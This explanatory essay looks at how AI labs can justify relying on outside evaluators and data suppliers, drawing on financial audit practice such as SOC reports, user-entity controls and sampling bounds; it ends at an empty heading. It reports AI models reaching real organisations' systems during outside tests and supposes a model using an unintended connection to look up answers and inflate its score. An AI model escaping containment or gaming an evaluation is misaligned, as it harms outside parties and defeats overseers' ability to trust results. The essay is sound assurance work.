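# How AI labs can justify relying on outside evaluators and data suppliers

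## What labs outsource, and what they then have to take on trust

AI labs, the companies that develop large AI models, depend on other organisations for some of their safety work. Outside firms, nonprofits and government institutes test the labs' models for dangerous abilities and attack them to find weaknesses. Other companies write or label training data. All of these organisations are suppliers, whether or not the labs pay them.

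A lab's public safety claims rely on this work. Suppose a lab announces that its new model gives no serious help to someone trying to build a biological weapon. Part of the evidence may be a test that a biosecurity group designed and scored. The lab did not run the test and perhaps could not watch it. If the group asked the wrong questions, the lab's claim rests on that mistake, and the lab is still responsible for the claim. For example, Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic took full responsibility when its models got into the systems of three real organisations during tests with an outside partner. What must a lab know about a supplier, and do for itself, before it can use the supplier's work to support a safety claim?

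### The three services

An evaluation tests what a model can do (a capability evaluation) or how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold (a safety evaluation). In November 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies model behaviour, agreed to a six-week pilot at OpenAI starting in early December. Its staff will work on OpenAI's premises and examine the tests OpenAI uses to look for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the scoring to earn a good score). According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, they will work with a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, and may read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists three other organisations in the programme: Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR, a nonprofit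 that evaluates the most capable models.

The Transluce pilot is mostly a check on tests that OpenAI designed. In other cases the supplier uses its own test. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how, before the release of GPT-5, outside groups applied their own methods to questions such as how long the model could work unsupervised and how well it could plan laboratory work. For gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI needed to know whether a malicious user could retrain it into something dangerous. The test required retraining the model at a scale that few organisations outside the big labs can manage, so OpenAI ran it and asked outsiders to review the method and results. Their comments changed the final procedure, but they had to rely on the records OpenAI gave them, which put them in a weaker position than if they had run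 the experiment themselves.

Red-teaming means attacking a model, or the safeguards around it, as an adversary would, but usage varies. OpenAI uses the term only for detailed attacks on particular safeguards, while the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, uses it for sessions in which domain experts probe either a model's abilities or its safeguards. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes two approaches. Experts may take the model through the fixed steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime, or start from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model gets.

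In a similar recent case, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), worked on safeguards against biological misuse. Their work led to concrete improvements in OpenAI's systems, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. Expert attacks take a lot of human effort. UK AISI says they often cover fewer areas than automated tests and that testers usually try each scenario only once, so a safeguard that held may have faced only one attempt.

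Labs also buy training data. People with the right background write example answers, pick the better of two model answers, or write the rubrics that software uses to grade a model's attempts. The judgement attached to an example ("correct", "harmful", "better than the other one") is its label, and training pushes the model towards whatever the labels reward. One current supplier is Mercor, which recruits professionals for this kind of work and has suffered a data breach that came through outside software. Evaluations also rely on bought judgements, so a bad label can spoil the test of a model as well as the model itself. UK AISI, for example, uses software graders that mark a model's answers against rubrics from domain experts, and it calibrates those graders with scores from human experts.

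Labs turn to outsiders for expertise, scale and independence. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading labs, says that outsiders can design tests in specialised or classified fields where the lab lacks data or knowledge, provide extra staff when testing is most intense, and apply methods that the lab did not choose. OpenAI describes the last benefit as protection against "self-confirmation", the tendency to find what one already believes.

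A lab's reason for outsourcing work affects how well it can check the result. A lab that hires virologists because it employs none is badly placed to judge their work. A lab that buys a hundred thousand labels because it has too few staff could have made any one of them itself, so it can at least redo a sample. A lab that pays for an independent test can repeat it in-house and may catch mistakes that way, but the repeat is not independent. To check whether the supplier was independent, the lab has to look at contracts, funding and editorial rights rather than scores.

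### Control, reliance and assurance

Financial auditors have a settled vocabulary for these situations. A control, in their sense, is a procedure that prevents an error or detects it in time. An engineer who tries to open a public website from the test machine before a hacking test begins, and who calls off the test if the page loads, is operating a control. (AI researchers also use "control" for methods of restraining a model that may be working against its operators. The audit sense is broader, and covers dull things like access lists and second signatures.)

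A lab relies on a supplier when it treats the supplier's work or controls as evidence for its own claim without redoing them. A lab that copies an outside score into its published safety documentation knows it is relying on the supplier's work. A lab that assumes the supplier has disconnected the test machine from the internet is relying on a control. It may never have noticed that assumption, and nobody at the supplier may have known that disconnecting the machine was their job.

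Assurance is justified confidence in a claim, based on evidence that someone has examined. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for reviews of AI companies. At the lower levels, reviewers depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system's properties. At higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation, and at the top level they can rule out material deception by the company. The paper puts the best practice of early 2026 at level one and describes levels three and four as not yet feasible.

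The scale describes outsiders assessing a lab, but the same reasoning applies to a lab assessing its supplier. A score emailed with a covering note gives the lab little assurance. The lab has much more assurance if it has read the transcripts, knows which version of the model the supplier tested, and has seen the record of the network check. Until it has that evidence, a lab under time pressure will rely on the supplier's reputation, which is evidence of how the supplier usually works but does not show what happened on the day of the test.

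### Four things to believe about a supplier

Depending on the service, a lab may need to believe any of four things:

- The supplier's results are valid. The test measured what the lab takes it to have measured, and measured it correctly.
- The supplier's data are uncorrupted. Nobody, through carelessness or intent, has put wrong, copied or poisoned items into the material on which the lab trains or tests.
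- The supplier contains the models it receives. A model under test cannot affect anything outside the test environment.
- The supplier keeps secrets and reports incidents. Confidential models and findings stay with the people entitled to them, and when something goes wrong the lab hears of it soon enough to act.

A lab needs different evidence for each belief. To judge whether an evaluation is valid, it would look at the kind of detail OpenAI thinks evaluators should disclose: which system they tested, what tools it had, how they tried to bring out its full ability, what resources they used and how they checked the results. For a batch of labels, it would instead want to know who wrote them and how often two labellers agreed. To check containment, it would look at network settings. For secrecy and reporting, it would look at access records and at what the contract requires the supplier to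 disclose.

Suppose a lab sends an unreleased model to a contractor for a capture-the-flag test, a hacking exercise in which the model must find a piece of text hidden on a target computer. The contractor reports that the model solved 60 per cent of the tasks. The lab then has a second team repeat the test in the same environment, and that team gets the same score. The match is decent evidence that the first score was not an accident, but it is no evidence that the test machines were cut off from the internet, because both teams could have got 60 per cent with the connection open. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes four incidents to a misconfiguration of that kind. The lab also can't use the matching scores to judge the labelled answers that the same contractor sold it earlier, or to tell whether a former employee of the contractor still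 has a working password.

In 2026 METR disclosed two security incidents: attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models, and later they systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A lab deciding whether to send METR confidential material should consider both incidents, and might count the disclosure in METR's favour as a sign that it reports problems. Neither incident is a reason to doubt METR's measurements of what models can do.

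A containment failure can make an evaluation's results invalid. A model with an unintended internet connection might look up the solution to a task, and its score would then overstate its skill. So a lab that learns of a containment failure has to check again whether the results are valid, even though proof of good containment would not have been evidence of validity.

Secrecy and reporting are listed together because both concern what information leaves the supplier and who gets it, but a supplier can be good at one and poor at the other. Reporting is also separate from containment, because a tester with excellent isolation may still have no agreed way to tell the lab outside working hours that the isolation has failed. After incidents in outside tests of its models, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would review what it expects of testers on isolation, credential handling, monitoring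 and the conditions for stopping a test. It also set out to establish clearer procedures for notifying it of incidents.

### Contractors, auditors and government institutes

An outside evaluator under contract works for the lab, which sets the question, or at least agrees to it, and uses the answer in its own decisions. The Frontier Model Forum's account of outside assessment mostly covers this arrangement and expressly excludes broader auditing. An auditor examines the lab's claims on behalf of people outside it, such as customers, insurers and governments. In frontier AI auditing, as Brundage and colleagues define it, a third party with deep access to non-public information rigorously verifies what the leading developers claim about safety and security, and evaluates their systems and practices against relevant standards.

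Outsiders need independent evaluators because they cannot check a lab's safety decisions themselves. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that some of the information behind its safety decisions would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its hardware, its governance and the models it uses only internally, because a test of one model can be accurate even if the lab handles everything around that model carelessly.

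The same organisation can be both a supplier and an auditor. OpenAI drew on outside evaluations for GPT-5, including METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's published risk report for outside readers. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had access to five passages missing from the public version of the report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark where non-public evidence had shaped its conclusions. It is therefore useful to ask whom each piece of work was for. A lab that has an auditor still has to check its suppliers. If a lab's claim rests on a contractor's test that nobody at the lab examined, the auditor verifying the claim has to examine the test or report that the lab didn't.

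An evaluator's independence matters most when the findings are meant for readers outside the lab. More than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks that evaluators working inside a lab not be owned or governed by any leading AI company, have no other significant business with one, and receive no payment that depends on their findings. Most private arrangements have lacked independence in at least one respect, because the lab chose the evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complains that safety claims still rest entirely on tests that companies produce or on vendors that companies select.

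Some outside testers are government institutes rather than vendors. They set their own priorities, can use national-security information that private contractors may never see, and also keep their own governments informed about what the models can do. But UK AISI tests models before release by working with the companies, and its findings are not a licence to release them. In *Early lessons*, written before the institute took its present name in February 2025, UK AISI judged the science too young for anyone to certify a system as safe.

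The depth of government testing also varies. UK AISI outlined three tiers. The lightest is a set of automated tests that takes a few days to run, and the institute had low confidence that such tests find the most a model can do. The heaviest includes full expert red-teaming, sometimes with trials that compare people working with and without the model, and can take several weeks. A lab's statement that a government institute has tested its model could refer to either of these, and the lab has to know which before it bases a claim on the result.

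## How auditors rely on a company they have not audited

Auditors of financial statements have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Suppose a manufacturer pays an outside company to run its payroll. Each month the manufacturer sends in the hours its employees worked. The payroll provider calculates pay and tax, transfers the money and sends back a summary, and the manufacturer copies the totals into its accounts. The manufacturer's auditor must give an opinion on those accounts, but the provider calculated the wages on its own computers and under its own controls. The provider may have hundreds of other customers, whose auditors all face the same problem.

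The provider usually hires an independent accountant to examine its controls and gives all its customers the same report. Auditors call the provider a service organization, the manufacturer a user entity, and the accountant a service auditor. In the United States, the report is called a SOC (System and Organization Controls) report.

O'Reilly's *AU-C 402 Audit Considerations Relating to an Entity Using a Service Organization*, a handbook chapter for practitioners, describes a common belief that a customer can rely totally on a service organization and needs few or no controls of its own. Under the auditing standards, the manufacturer's auditor remains responsible for the whole opinion and has to work out how much evidence the provider's report gives about this manufacturer's wages.

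### The standards

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) set the pattern in 1992 with Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70, or SAS 70. Companies were outsourcing more of their work, from single tasks to whole departments, and AICPA explained in its guide to SAS 70 that auditors might need information about the controls at the firms that took the work on. SAS 70 covered both the accountant who wrote the report and the auditor who read it. AICPA later gave each a separate standard, a change that GAO (2009), the US government's audit office, supported because it made the rules clearer. According to O'Reilly's *AU 324*, the new standard for service auditors applied to reports on periods ending on or after June 15, 2011. Its successor, AT-C 320, is still in force, and AICPA's *Reporting on an Examination of Controls at a Service Organization* (2025) is the current guide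 to it. AU-C 402 covers the customer's auditor. The international equivalents are ISAE 3402 for service auditors and ISA 402 for customers' auditors. For companies listed in the United States, a single standard, PCAOB's *AS 2601*, still covers both jobs. (PCAOB is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates those companies' auditors.)

### What a SOC report contains

The provider's managers describe the service they offer, how a customer's data moves through their system, and which controls they operate. The service auditor may draft this description, but the managers remain responsible for it. They also sign an assertion, a formal statement that the description is fair and the controls are suitably designed. In the fuller type of report, they also assert that the controls worked.

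In a report on financial controls, the description lists control objectives. A payroll provider might have the objective that nobody can change an employee's bank details without authority, and list a control for it, such as a second clerk's approval of every change. The provider, a regulator or a group of customers can set the objectives. If the provider sets them, the service auditor has to be satisfied that they are reasonable and consistent with the provider's contracts. The service auditor's opinion covers only the listed objectives, so if none of them concerns overtime rates, a report that finds no problems contains no evidence about overtime.

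The service auditor then gathers evidence by questioning staff, inspecting records, watching people work and, in the fuller type of report, testing whether the controls operated. For each control tested, the service auditor reports the objective, the test and the result, in enough detail for a customer's auditor to judge how much to rely on the test. The service auditor also reports exceptions, where a control did not work as described, such as a change of bank details that only one clerk had approved. The report includes the cause of an exception, and whether the provider has fixed the problem, if the service auditor knows.

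The service auditor then gives an opinion, which offers reasonable but not absolute assurance. A service auditor who finds a serious problem qualifies the opinion. In one of the PCAOB's model paragraphs, the provider's description mentions passwords that keep unauthorised people out of the system, but the service auditor has found that two of the four applications do not require them. The service auditor also states that nobody tested the controls at individual customers, and warns readers against assuming the conclusions will hold in the future.

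A service auditor who comes across fraud or uncorrected errors that affect a provider's customers must find out whether the provider has told those customers. If the provider has not and will not, the service auditor goes to the provider's audit committee and, if that fails, considers resigning. PCAOB does not list telling the customers directly as one of the steps.

ANS Group's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2024) is a public example from a company that sells managed IT services. It opens with the managers' assertion, followed by the service auditor's report and then the managers' description of the system. It covers only controls relevant to security, over the twelve months to July 31, 2024. A customer worried about something else, such as the service's availability during a power cut, would need other evidence.

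### SOC 1 and SOC 2, Type 1 and Type 2

A SOC report's number indicates the subject of the examination, and its Type indicates whether the service auditor tested the controls over time. *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (Blanco-Best, 2022) compares the subjects and intended readers of these examinations.

| | SOC 1 | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Controls that affect customers' financial reporting | Controls relevant to security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy |
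| Yardstick | The control objectives in the provider's description | The provider's commitments to customers and its system requirements, judged by AICPA's trust services criteria |
| Payroll example | Pay calculations use the approved rates | Outsiders cannot read employees' bank details |
| Readers | The provider, its customers and the auditors of their accounts | The provider, and customers, partners, regulators and others who know enough about the system |

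The manufacturer's auditor wants a SOC 1 report because the auditor is checking whether the wages in the accounts are right. A SOC 2 report on the same provider might be useful to the manufacturer's security team. AICPA's *Interpretation No. 1 of AU-C Section 402* (2022) addresses whether and how a financial auditor may use a SOC 2 report.

Providers can also publish a SOC 3 report, which covers the same subjects as a SOC 2 report but which anyone may read. According to AICPA's *Introduction and Background*, the opening chapter of its 2017 guide to SOC 1, a SOC 3 report omits the descriptions of the system and the tests. Readers therefore get the service auditor's conclusion but have little means of judging whether it applies to the service they buy.

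A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls at a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often a year. Suppose a service auditor visits the payroll provider on June 30 and sees that the software requires a second clerk's approval before it changes anyone's bank details. That is enough for a Type 1 opinion. In August the clerks might start sharing one password and approving their own changes because they are short-staffed, and the Type 1 report would not show this.

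A Type 1 report can help the manufacturer's auditor understand the payroll system and plan the audit, but the PCAOB does not allow the auditor to lower the assessed risk of control failure because of it. Most of what an AI lab receives from its suppliers, such as a written procedure or a diagram of the test network, is at best comparable to Type 1 evidence. The equivalent of Type 2 evidence would be a year of independently examined records showing that staff followed the procedure each time.

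### Before the manufacturer's auditor can rely on the report

The auditor may not need to rely on the provider's controls. In its version of ISA 402, the FRC, the UK's audit regulator, gives examples of checks that a payroll customer can make itself. The manufacturer can compare the data it sent with the reports it gets back, recalculate a sample of payslips, and check whether the total looks reasonable. If the auditor tests those checks and finds that they work, it can draw a conclusion about the wages regardless of the provider's controls.

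This works because the manufacturer knows what it sent. If the provider also recorded the hours and kept the only copy, the manufacturer would have little to compare the results with. Asking the provider to confirm its own figures would add almost nothing, since the confirmation would come from the same records. The auditor would then need a Type 2 report, or somebody would have to test the controls at the provider.

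If there is a Type 2 report, the auditor has to find out who wrote it. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a related standard on auditing internal controls, tells auditors to ask about the service auditor's reputation, competence and independence. Professional bodies can help with these inquiries, and the FRC suggests asking whether a regulator oversees the service auditor. The service auditor should be independent of the payroll provider, but not necessarily of every customer. These checks are worth making because a careless or even false report can look much like a good one.

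The auditor next checks the report's scope, since a provider with several products may have a report on only one of them. Deloitte's *Reviewing third-party SOC reports*, a 2025 guide for customers, recommends checking that the report covers the services and locations the customer uses, and that the service auditor tested the files and summaries the customer receives. It warns that customers who are confused by the jargon sometimes obtain and rely on the wrong report. The manufacturer's auditor would look for a control objective and a test relevant to each wage figure. The auditor also has to look for controls that the report assumes the manufacturer operates, and for any part of the service that the provider has subcontracted.

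The period covered by the provider's report also has to fit the manufacturer's financial year. If the financial year runs from January to December and the report covers October to September, the tests cover the first nine months of the year and miss the last three. If the two periods did not overlap at all, the auditor could not rely on the tests without further work, because they would contain no evidence about the year under audit.

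Deloitte calls the months the report does not cover the bridge period. Providers often fill it with a bridge letter, in which they tell customers whether their controls have changed materially since the report. The service auditor has not tested what the letter says. The PCAOB wants the auditor to ask the manufacturer's managers whether their contacts at the provider have left, the monthly summaries look different, the contract has changed, or anyone has found mistakes in the pay. The need for more evidence grows with the length of the gap, the importance of the service, and any errors or changes discovered. After three months without errors or changes, a few questions and a closer look at the December payroll might be enough. If the provider moved to new software in October, the auditor would probably want someone to test the new controls.

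The FRC points out that exceptions, or even a qualified opinion, do not automatically make a report useless. Suppose the service auditor looked at 25 employees who had left the provider and found that two could still log in a month later. The manufacturer's auditor should ask whether the failure affects this manufacturer's wages and whether another control in the report would have caught any misuse. Deloitte adds that the provider or the service auditor may have checked for actual harm, for example by looking at whether either former employee had logged in after leaving. If neither had, and other people reviewed every payment, the auditor might keep relying on the report, but two unexplained changes to bank details in the same month would be harder to dismiss.

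If the report is not enough, the auditor can discuss the tests with the service auditor, read the working papers, ask for specific extra tests, or visit the provider and do the tests in person. Much of this depends on the provider's consent, and Deloitte notes that a customer without a right to audit in its contract may be unable to get access. An auditor who still can't get the evidence must qualify the opinion on the manufacturer's accounts or decline to give one.

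The auditor also can't pass responsibility to the service auditor. The PCAOB forbids citing the service auditor's report as part of the basis for the opinion, since the service auditor never examined any part of the manufacturer's accounts. A promise from the provider to compensate the manufacturer for mistakes doesn't help much either. As the FRC says, an indemnity has no direct bearing on whether the figures are wrong, though it does affect whether the manufacturer could survive if they were. Similarly, a contract that makes an evaluator liable for damage may be worth having for a lab, but it is no evidence that the evaluator's test network is closed.

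### How unjustified reliance understates risk

Auditors have a simple model for this. PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines audit risk as the risk that the auditor gives the wrong opinion on accounts that contain a material error, meaning one big enough to matter to readers. The model breaks it into three parts:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is how prone a figure is to material error before anyone considers the company's controls. Control risk is the chance that those controls fail to prevent such an error or catch it in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own checks then miss it. The first two depend on the company and its controls, so the auditor can lower only detection risk, by checking more.

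PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on sampling, includes a worked table using a more detailed version of the same formula. It assumes a target audit risk of 5 per cent and the maximum inherent risk, 100 per cent. If the manufacturer's auditor reads the provider's report and puts control risk at 10 per cent, the auditor's own checks can have a detection risk of 50 per cent, because 1.0 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05. Recalculating a few payslips might be enough. An auditor who did not rely on the provider's controls at all would need a detection risk of 5 per cent, which requires a much bigger sample.

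Now suppose the auditor was wrong to rely on the report because it covered a different payroll product, and nobody has tested the controls on the one the manufacturer uses. The auditor's sample is still small, so the true audit risk depends on how good those untested controls are.

| Control risk the auditor assumed | Actual control risk | Detection risk of the auditor's checks | Audit risk the auditor calculated | Actual audit risk |
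|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 50% | 50% | 5% | 25% |
| 10% | 100% | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In the third row, the true risk is ten times what the auditor believes, and the auditor cannot tell this from their own calculation. The true risk is this high because the auditor overrates the provider's controls and then uses that rating as a reason to do less checking.

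The same thing can happen with training data. A lab might believe that its data supplier's reviewers catch nine out of ten bad batches of labels, and so run only a spot check that catches half of the rest. The lab would then expect one bad batch in twenty to get through. If the supplier skipped the review to meet a deadline, half of the bad batches would get through.

The PCAOB warns that the model leaves out some factors and is not meant as a full mathematical formula. Multiplying the risks also works only if detection risk means the chance of missing errors that have already got past the controls, and those may be harder to spot than ordinary ones. For example, if the lab's staff check labels against the same mistaken instructions that the supplier's reviewers used, they will tend to miss the same errors.

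The PCAOB's *AS 2201* requires an auditor to test a supplier's control directly before concluding that it works, even if nothing has gone wrong. An auditor who finds no errors in the wages may take that into account when deciding how much to test, but there may have been no errors for the control to catch that year. Similarly, a hundred hacking tests without an incident would not prove that an evaluator had checked the network before each one. The connection may have been closed by luck, or no model may have tried to use it.

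### What 25 clean items can prove

An auditor who tests a control directly usually tests a sample. Suppose the service auditor picks 25 changes of bank details at random from the year and finds that a second clerk approved every one. The control could still have failed fairly often among the changes the auditor didn't pick.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that 25 random items all turn out clean is (1 − *p*)^25. With a failure rate of 5 per cent, that chance is about 28 per cent, so a clean sample would be no surprise. To find the failure rate at which a clean sample becomes unlikely, say a one-in-ten event, set the expression equal to 0.10 and solve:

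(1 − *p*)^25 = 0.10, so *p* = 1 − 0.10^(1/25) ≈ 0.088

If an auditor tests 25 items and finds no failures, the auditor can conclude with 90 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 9 per cent. Ninety per cent confidence means that if the true rate were 8.8 per cent or more, a sample of 25 would contain no failures at most one time in ten. If the provider handled 4,000 changes of bank details that year, the result would still be consistent with about 350 of them having gone through without a second approval.

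Larger samples lower the bound on the failure rate, but slowly. PCAOB's *AS 2315* gives an example in which 60 items with no failures are adequate if the auditor can tolerate a failure rate of 5 per cent. By the formula, the chance of 60 clean items at that rate is under 5 per cent. Lowering the bound to 1 per cent at 90 per cent confidence takes 230 clean items. The total number of transactions makes almost no difference unless it is very small, so a bigger provider does not need a proportionally bigger sample.

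A failed control does not always lead to an error, since the clerk may have forgotten to approve a change that was genuine. An auditor may therefore accept a failure rate of several per cent for wages, particularly if the manufacturer's own checks would catch a large mistake. That rate is harder to accept for an evaluator's network check, where one failure could let a model reach a real company's computers. If the evaluator ran a thousand hacking tests in a year, and an accountant examined 25 of them and found the check in order each time, more than eighty of the others could still have started without it.

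The customer may not know how big the sample was. Under PCAOB's interpretation of the standard, a service auditor who finds exceptions should report the sample size along with their number and nature. If the auditor finds none, the report can just say "No relevant exceptions noted", so a customer who wants to work out the bound has to ask for the sample size.

The formula also assumes that the service auditor drew the sample from the right list. *AS 2315* gives the example of money that customers owe a company. An auditor who writes to the customers on the company's list will never find the ones missing from it. Likewise, an accountant who samples an evaluator's log of completed network checks will find only completed checks. To find tests that began without a completed check, the accountant has to start from a list of tests.

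### What a SOC 2 report on an AI supplier would cover

An evaluator or a data company can commission a SOC 2 examination like any other service business, and a lab might reasonably ask for one. It would be most useful for judging whether the supplier keeps secrets. A Type 2 report on security and confidentiality could show whether the supplier controlled access to a lab's unreleased model, whether it closed the accounts of people who left, and how it responded to break-ins. A lab that wants to hear about incidents within hours should still put that in the contract, then check whether the report covers it as one of the supplier's commitments.

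Whether the report provides evidence about containment depends on how the supplier defined the system's boundaries. A company can have excellent controls over its email, laptops and customer records but leave its test machines out of the system description. Security controls also tend to be designed to keep intruders out, whereas a lab needs to know that the model can't get out. The lab should check whether the description includes the test environment and whether the auditor tested controls on outgoing connections. If the report includes neither, it provides no evidence about containment, even if the auditor's opinion is favorable.

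Training data falls partly within the scope. Controls on access and on changes to stored files can make it harder to tamper with finished labels, but they do not show that the person who wrote a label knew the subject or that two experts would have agreed on the label.

A SOC 2 examination would not test whether an evaluation measures what it is supposed to measure. The closest-sounding category, processing integrity, concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. Suppose a supplier uses 500 biology questions to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Its software might put every question to the right version of the model, save every answer and add up the marks correctly, and the service auditor could report no exceptions. But if the answers to all 500 questions are in undergraduate textbooks, the lab can learn very little from the score about whether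 the model could help build a weapon, and nothing in a SOC 2 examination would reveal that.

Timing is also a bigger problem for AI evaluators than for payroll providers. AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) lists new technologies, changes in processing volume and changes of key staff as sources of risk for a service business. An AI evaluator may face all of them within a few months. Its report might cover a year in which it tested only models that could not find a way through its network, and a lab might then send it one that can during the bridge period. A bridge letter could truthfully say that the controls had not changed, even though they now faced a more capable model than the service auditor had considered.

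Accountants can examine subjects beyond the standard SOC 2 ones. *AICPA issues FAQs on SOC 2, SOC 3 engagements* (Tysiac) lists a question on whether a SOC 2 report can cover additional subject matter and criteria. AT-C 205, the general American standard for examinations, already provides the framework for SOC 2, and an accountant could in principle use it to examine an evaluator's containment controls. The obstacle is finding suitable criteria. It is easy to check whether a test machine blocked outgoing traffic, but it would be much harder to write criteria that an accountant could use to judge whether a test of deception is valid.

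A more modest option is an agreed-upon procedures engagement, in which the parties agree on the exact steps and the accountant carries them out and reports the findings, without giving an overall opinion. For example, a lab and an evaluator could agree that the accountant will pick 60 tests at random from the lab's own record of when its model was in use, and look for a network check dated before each one. The accountant would then report how many of the 60 tests had such a check. The lab would need someone who understands hacking tests to judge whether trying to load one public website is a good enough check.

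## The controls each side assumes the other is running

A payroll provider can promise to pay only the people on a manufacturer's staff list, but it can't know that a worker has resigned. Someone at the manufacturer has to take the worker off the list. If nobody does, the provider will keep paying the worker, even though all of its own controls work.

Auditors call the manufacturer's part of this a complementary user-entity control. The AICPA, in a definition O'Reilly reproduces, describes these as controls that the provider's managers assumed, when designing the service, customers would operate. If the provider needs such a control to achieve one of its stated control objectives, the managers identify it in their description of the system.

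The service auditor does not test the complementary controls, because customers run them. Fieldguide, which sells software to auditors, gives an example of how this can go wrong. An audit team receives a favourable SOC 2 report on a client's supplier and accepts it. Months later, an inspector asks who confirmed that the client had removed access for the employees it let go. The report was written on the assumption that the client did this, but nobody on the audit team had checked. The AICPA restricts SOC 2 reports to readers who know, among other things, what the complementary controls are and how they interact with the supplier's own.

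### What the contract leaves out

These controls differ from ordinary contract duties. *Understanding Complementary User Entity Controls*, a guide from the accounting firm Wolf & Company, illustrates the difference with two examples. In the first, a customer of an online software service has a contract duty to name its administrators, and the supplier can't set up the service until it does. In the second, a supplier installs a server in the customer's own server room. The supplier can't control who enters the room, so it assumes that the customer keeps unauthorised people out.

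A customer who forgets to name an administrator will soon find out because nobody can log in, but one who leaves the server room unlocked may never notice, since the service still works.

To find these assumptions, the service auditor asks the supplier's managers what they expect of customers and then reads the contracts and user guides. The expectations that belong in the report are typically the ones those documents don't spell out, so a customer's lawyers could miss them even after reading the whole contract. Some SOC reports contain no complementary controls, which Wolf & Company says are not mandatory.

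If an evaluator has never commissioned a SOC report, perhaps nobody has ever asked its managers what they assume a lab will do. The lab should ask them, and should also write down what it assumes about the evaluator. The two can then turn the important assumptions into contract duties, each assigned to one side.

### When the supplier has suppliers

Suppose the payroll provider keeps its data on a hosting company's computers. The hosting company is a sub-supplier, which auditors call a "subservice organization", and the provider's managers can deal with it in two ways.

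Under the inclusive method, the provider describes the hosting company's relevant controls alongside its own, and the service auditor tests both. The hosting company's managers must also sign an assertion about their controls, according to Schneider Downs, another accounting firm. Under the carve-out method, the provider mentions the hosting service in its description but leaves out the hosting company's controls, and the service auditor does not test them. The provider must still state what types of control it expects the hosting company to operate. Schneider Downs calls these "complementary subservice organization controls" if the provider can't meet its objectives without them.

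Under a carve-out, the provider must still supervise the hosting company. ISAE 3402, the international standard for service auditors, keeps this monitoring within the scope of the examination. According to the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition, *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022), the monitoring may include reviewing a report on the sub-supplier's controls. In a weak case, the service auditor may therefore have established little more than that someone at the provider read another auditor's report.

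Providers usually choose the carve-out. Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* describes the inclusive method as rare, because the sub-supplier has to give the auditor access and the logistics are difficult. The carve-out spares the provider this trouble, but the customer must then obtain the hosting company's own report and check its scope. If the hosting company has no report, the provider can still carve it out, but HBS's *SOC Reporting Controls of Subservice Organization* warns that customers may then question whether the provider's report is complete.

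PCAOB's *AI 18* gives the example of a bank's trust department that uses an independent company to process its data. The auditor of one of the trust department's customers has to determine whether that company's processing affects anything significant in the customer's accounts, and PCAOB says the auditor may need to consider the controls at both the trust department and the company.

The hosting company's report may also list complementary controls that its customer, the payroll provider, is expected to run. An AI evaluator that rents test machines from a cloud company could be in the same position. The cloud company might assume in its report that customers set their own firewall rules, while the evaluator's report carves out the cloud company. A lab that reads only the evaluator's report could easily conclude that the cloud company manages the firewall.

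Accountants offer one examination that allows no carve-out. Blanco-Best explains that in a SOC for Cybersecurity examination, a company's managers are responsible for every control in their security programme, including those that outsiders perform, and must describe them all. A lab's public safety claim is closer to this kind of examination, because a reader who learns that a lab tested its model safely will assume that this includes the rented machines.

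### What the lab may claim

Call the supplier's guarantee G and the condition it depends on A. The supplier's evidence supports a conditional statement:

if A, then G

To claim G, a lab also has to show A. Otherwise G may be true, but the lab can't infer it from the supplier's evidence. If that evidence leaves out a sub-supplier whose controls also matter, the statement becomes "if A and B, then G", and someone has to show B too.

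For example, let G be "the model under test cannot reach the internet". The evaluator has blocked all outbound traffic from its test machines. But the model runs on the lab's servers, where it may be able to use a web search tool. Its searches would go out from the lab, bypassing the evaluator's firewall. The evaluator's guarantee therefore depends on condition A, that the lab has switched the tool off for this test.

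A is one of the lab's own controls, so the lab may be tempted to take it for granted. A policy requiring engineers to switch off search for outside tests is evidence of the control's design, like a Type 1 report. To claim G for a test run last Thursday, the lab needs that day's settings for the account the evaluator used.

Small doubts about individual conditions also add up. Suppose a guarantee depends on six conditions, and the lab is 95 per cent sure of each. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all six hold is 0.95^6, or about 74 per cent. Without assuming independence, the lab can say only that the chance is between 70 per cent (if no two conditions ever fail together) and 95 per cent (if all six always fail together).

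A lab that can't show that A held can add its own equivalent control, repeat the test with A in place, or publish the narrower claim with the condition attached. For example, it could write "The model had no internet access, provided that search was off, which we did not record," which is embarrassing to admit but accurate.

### How the condition fails

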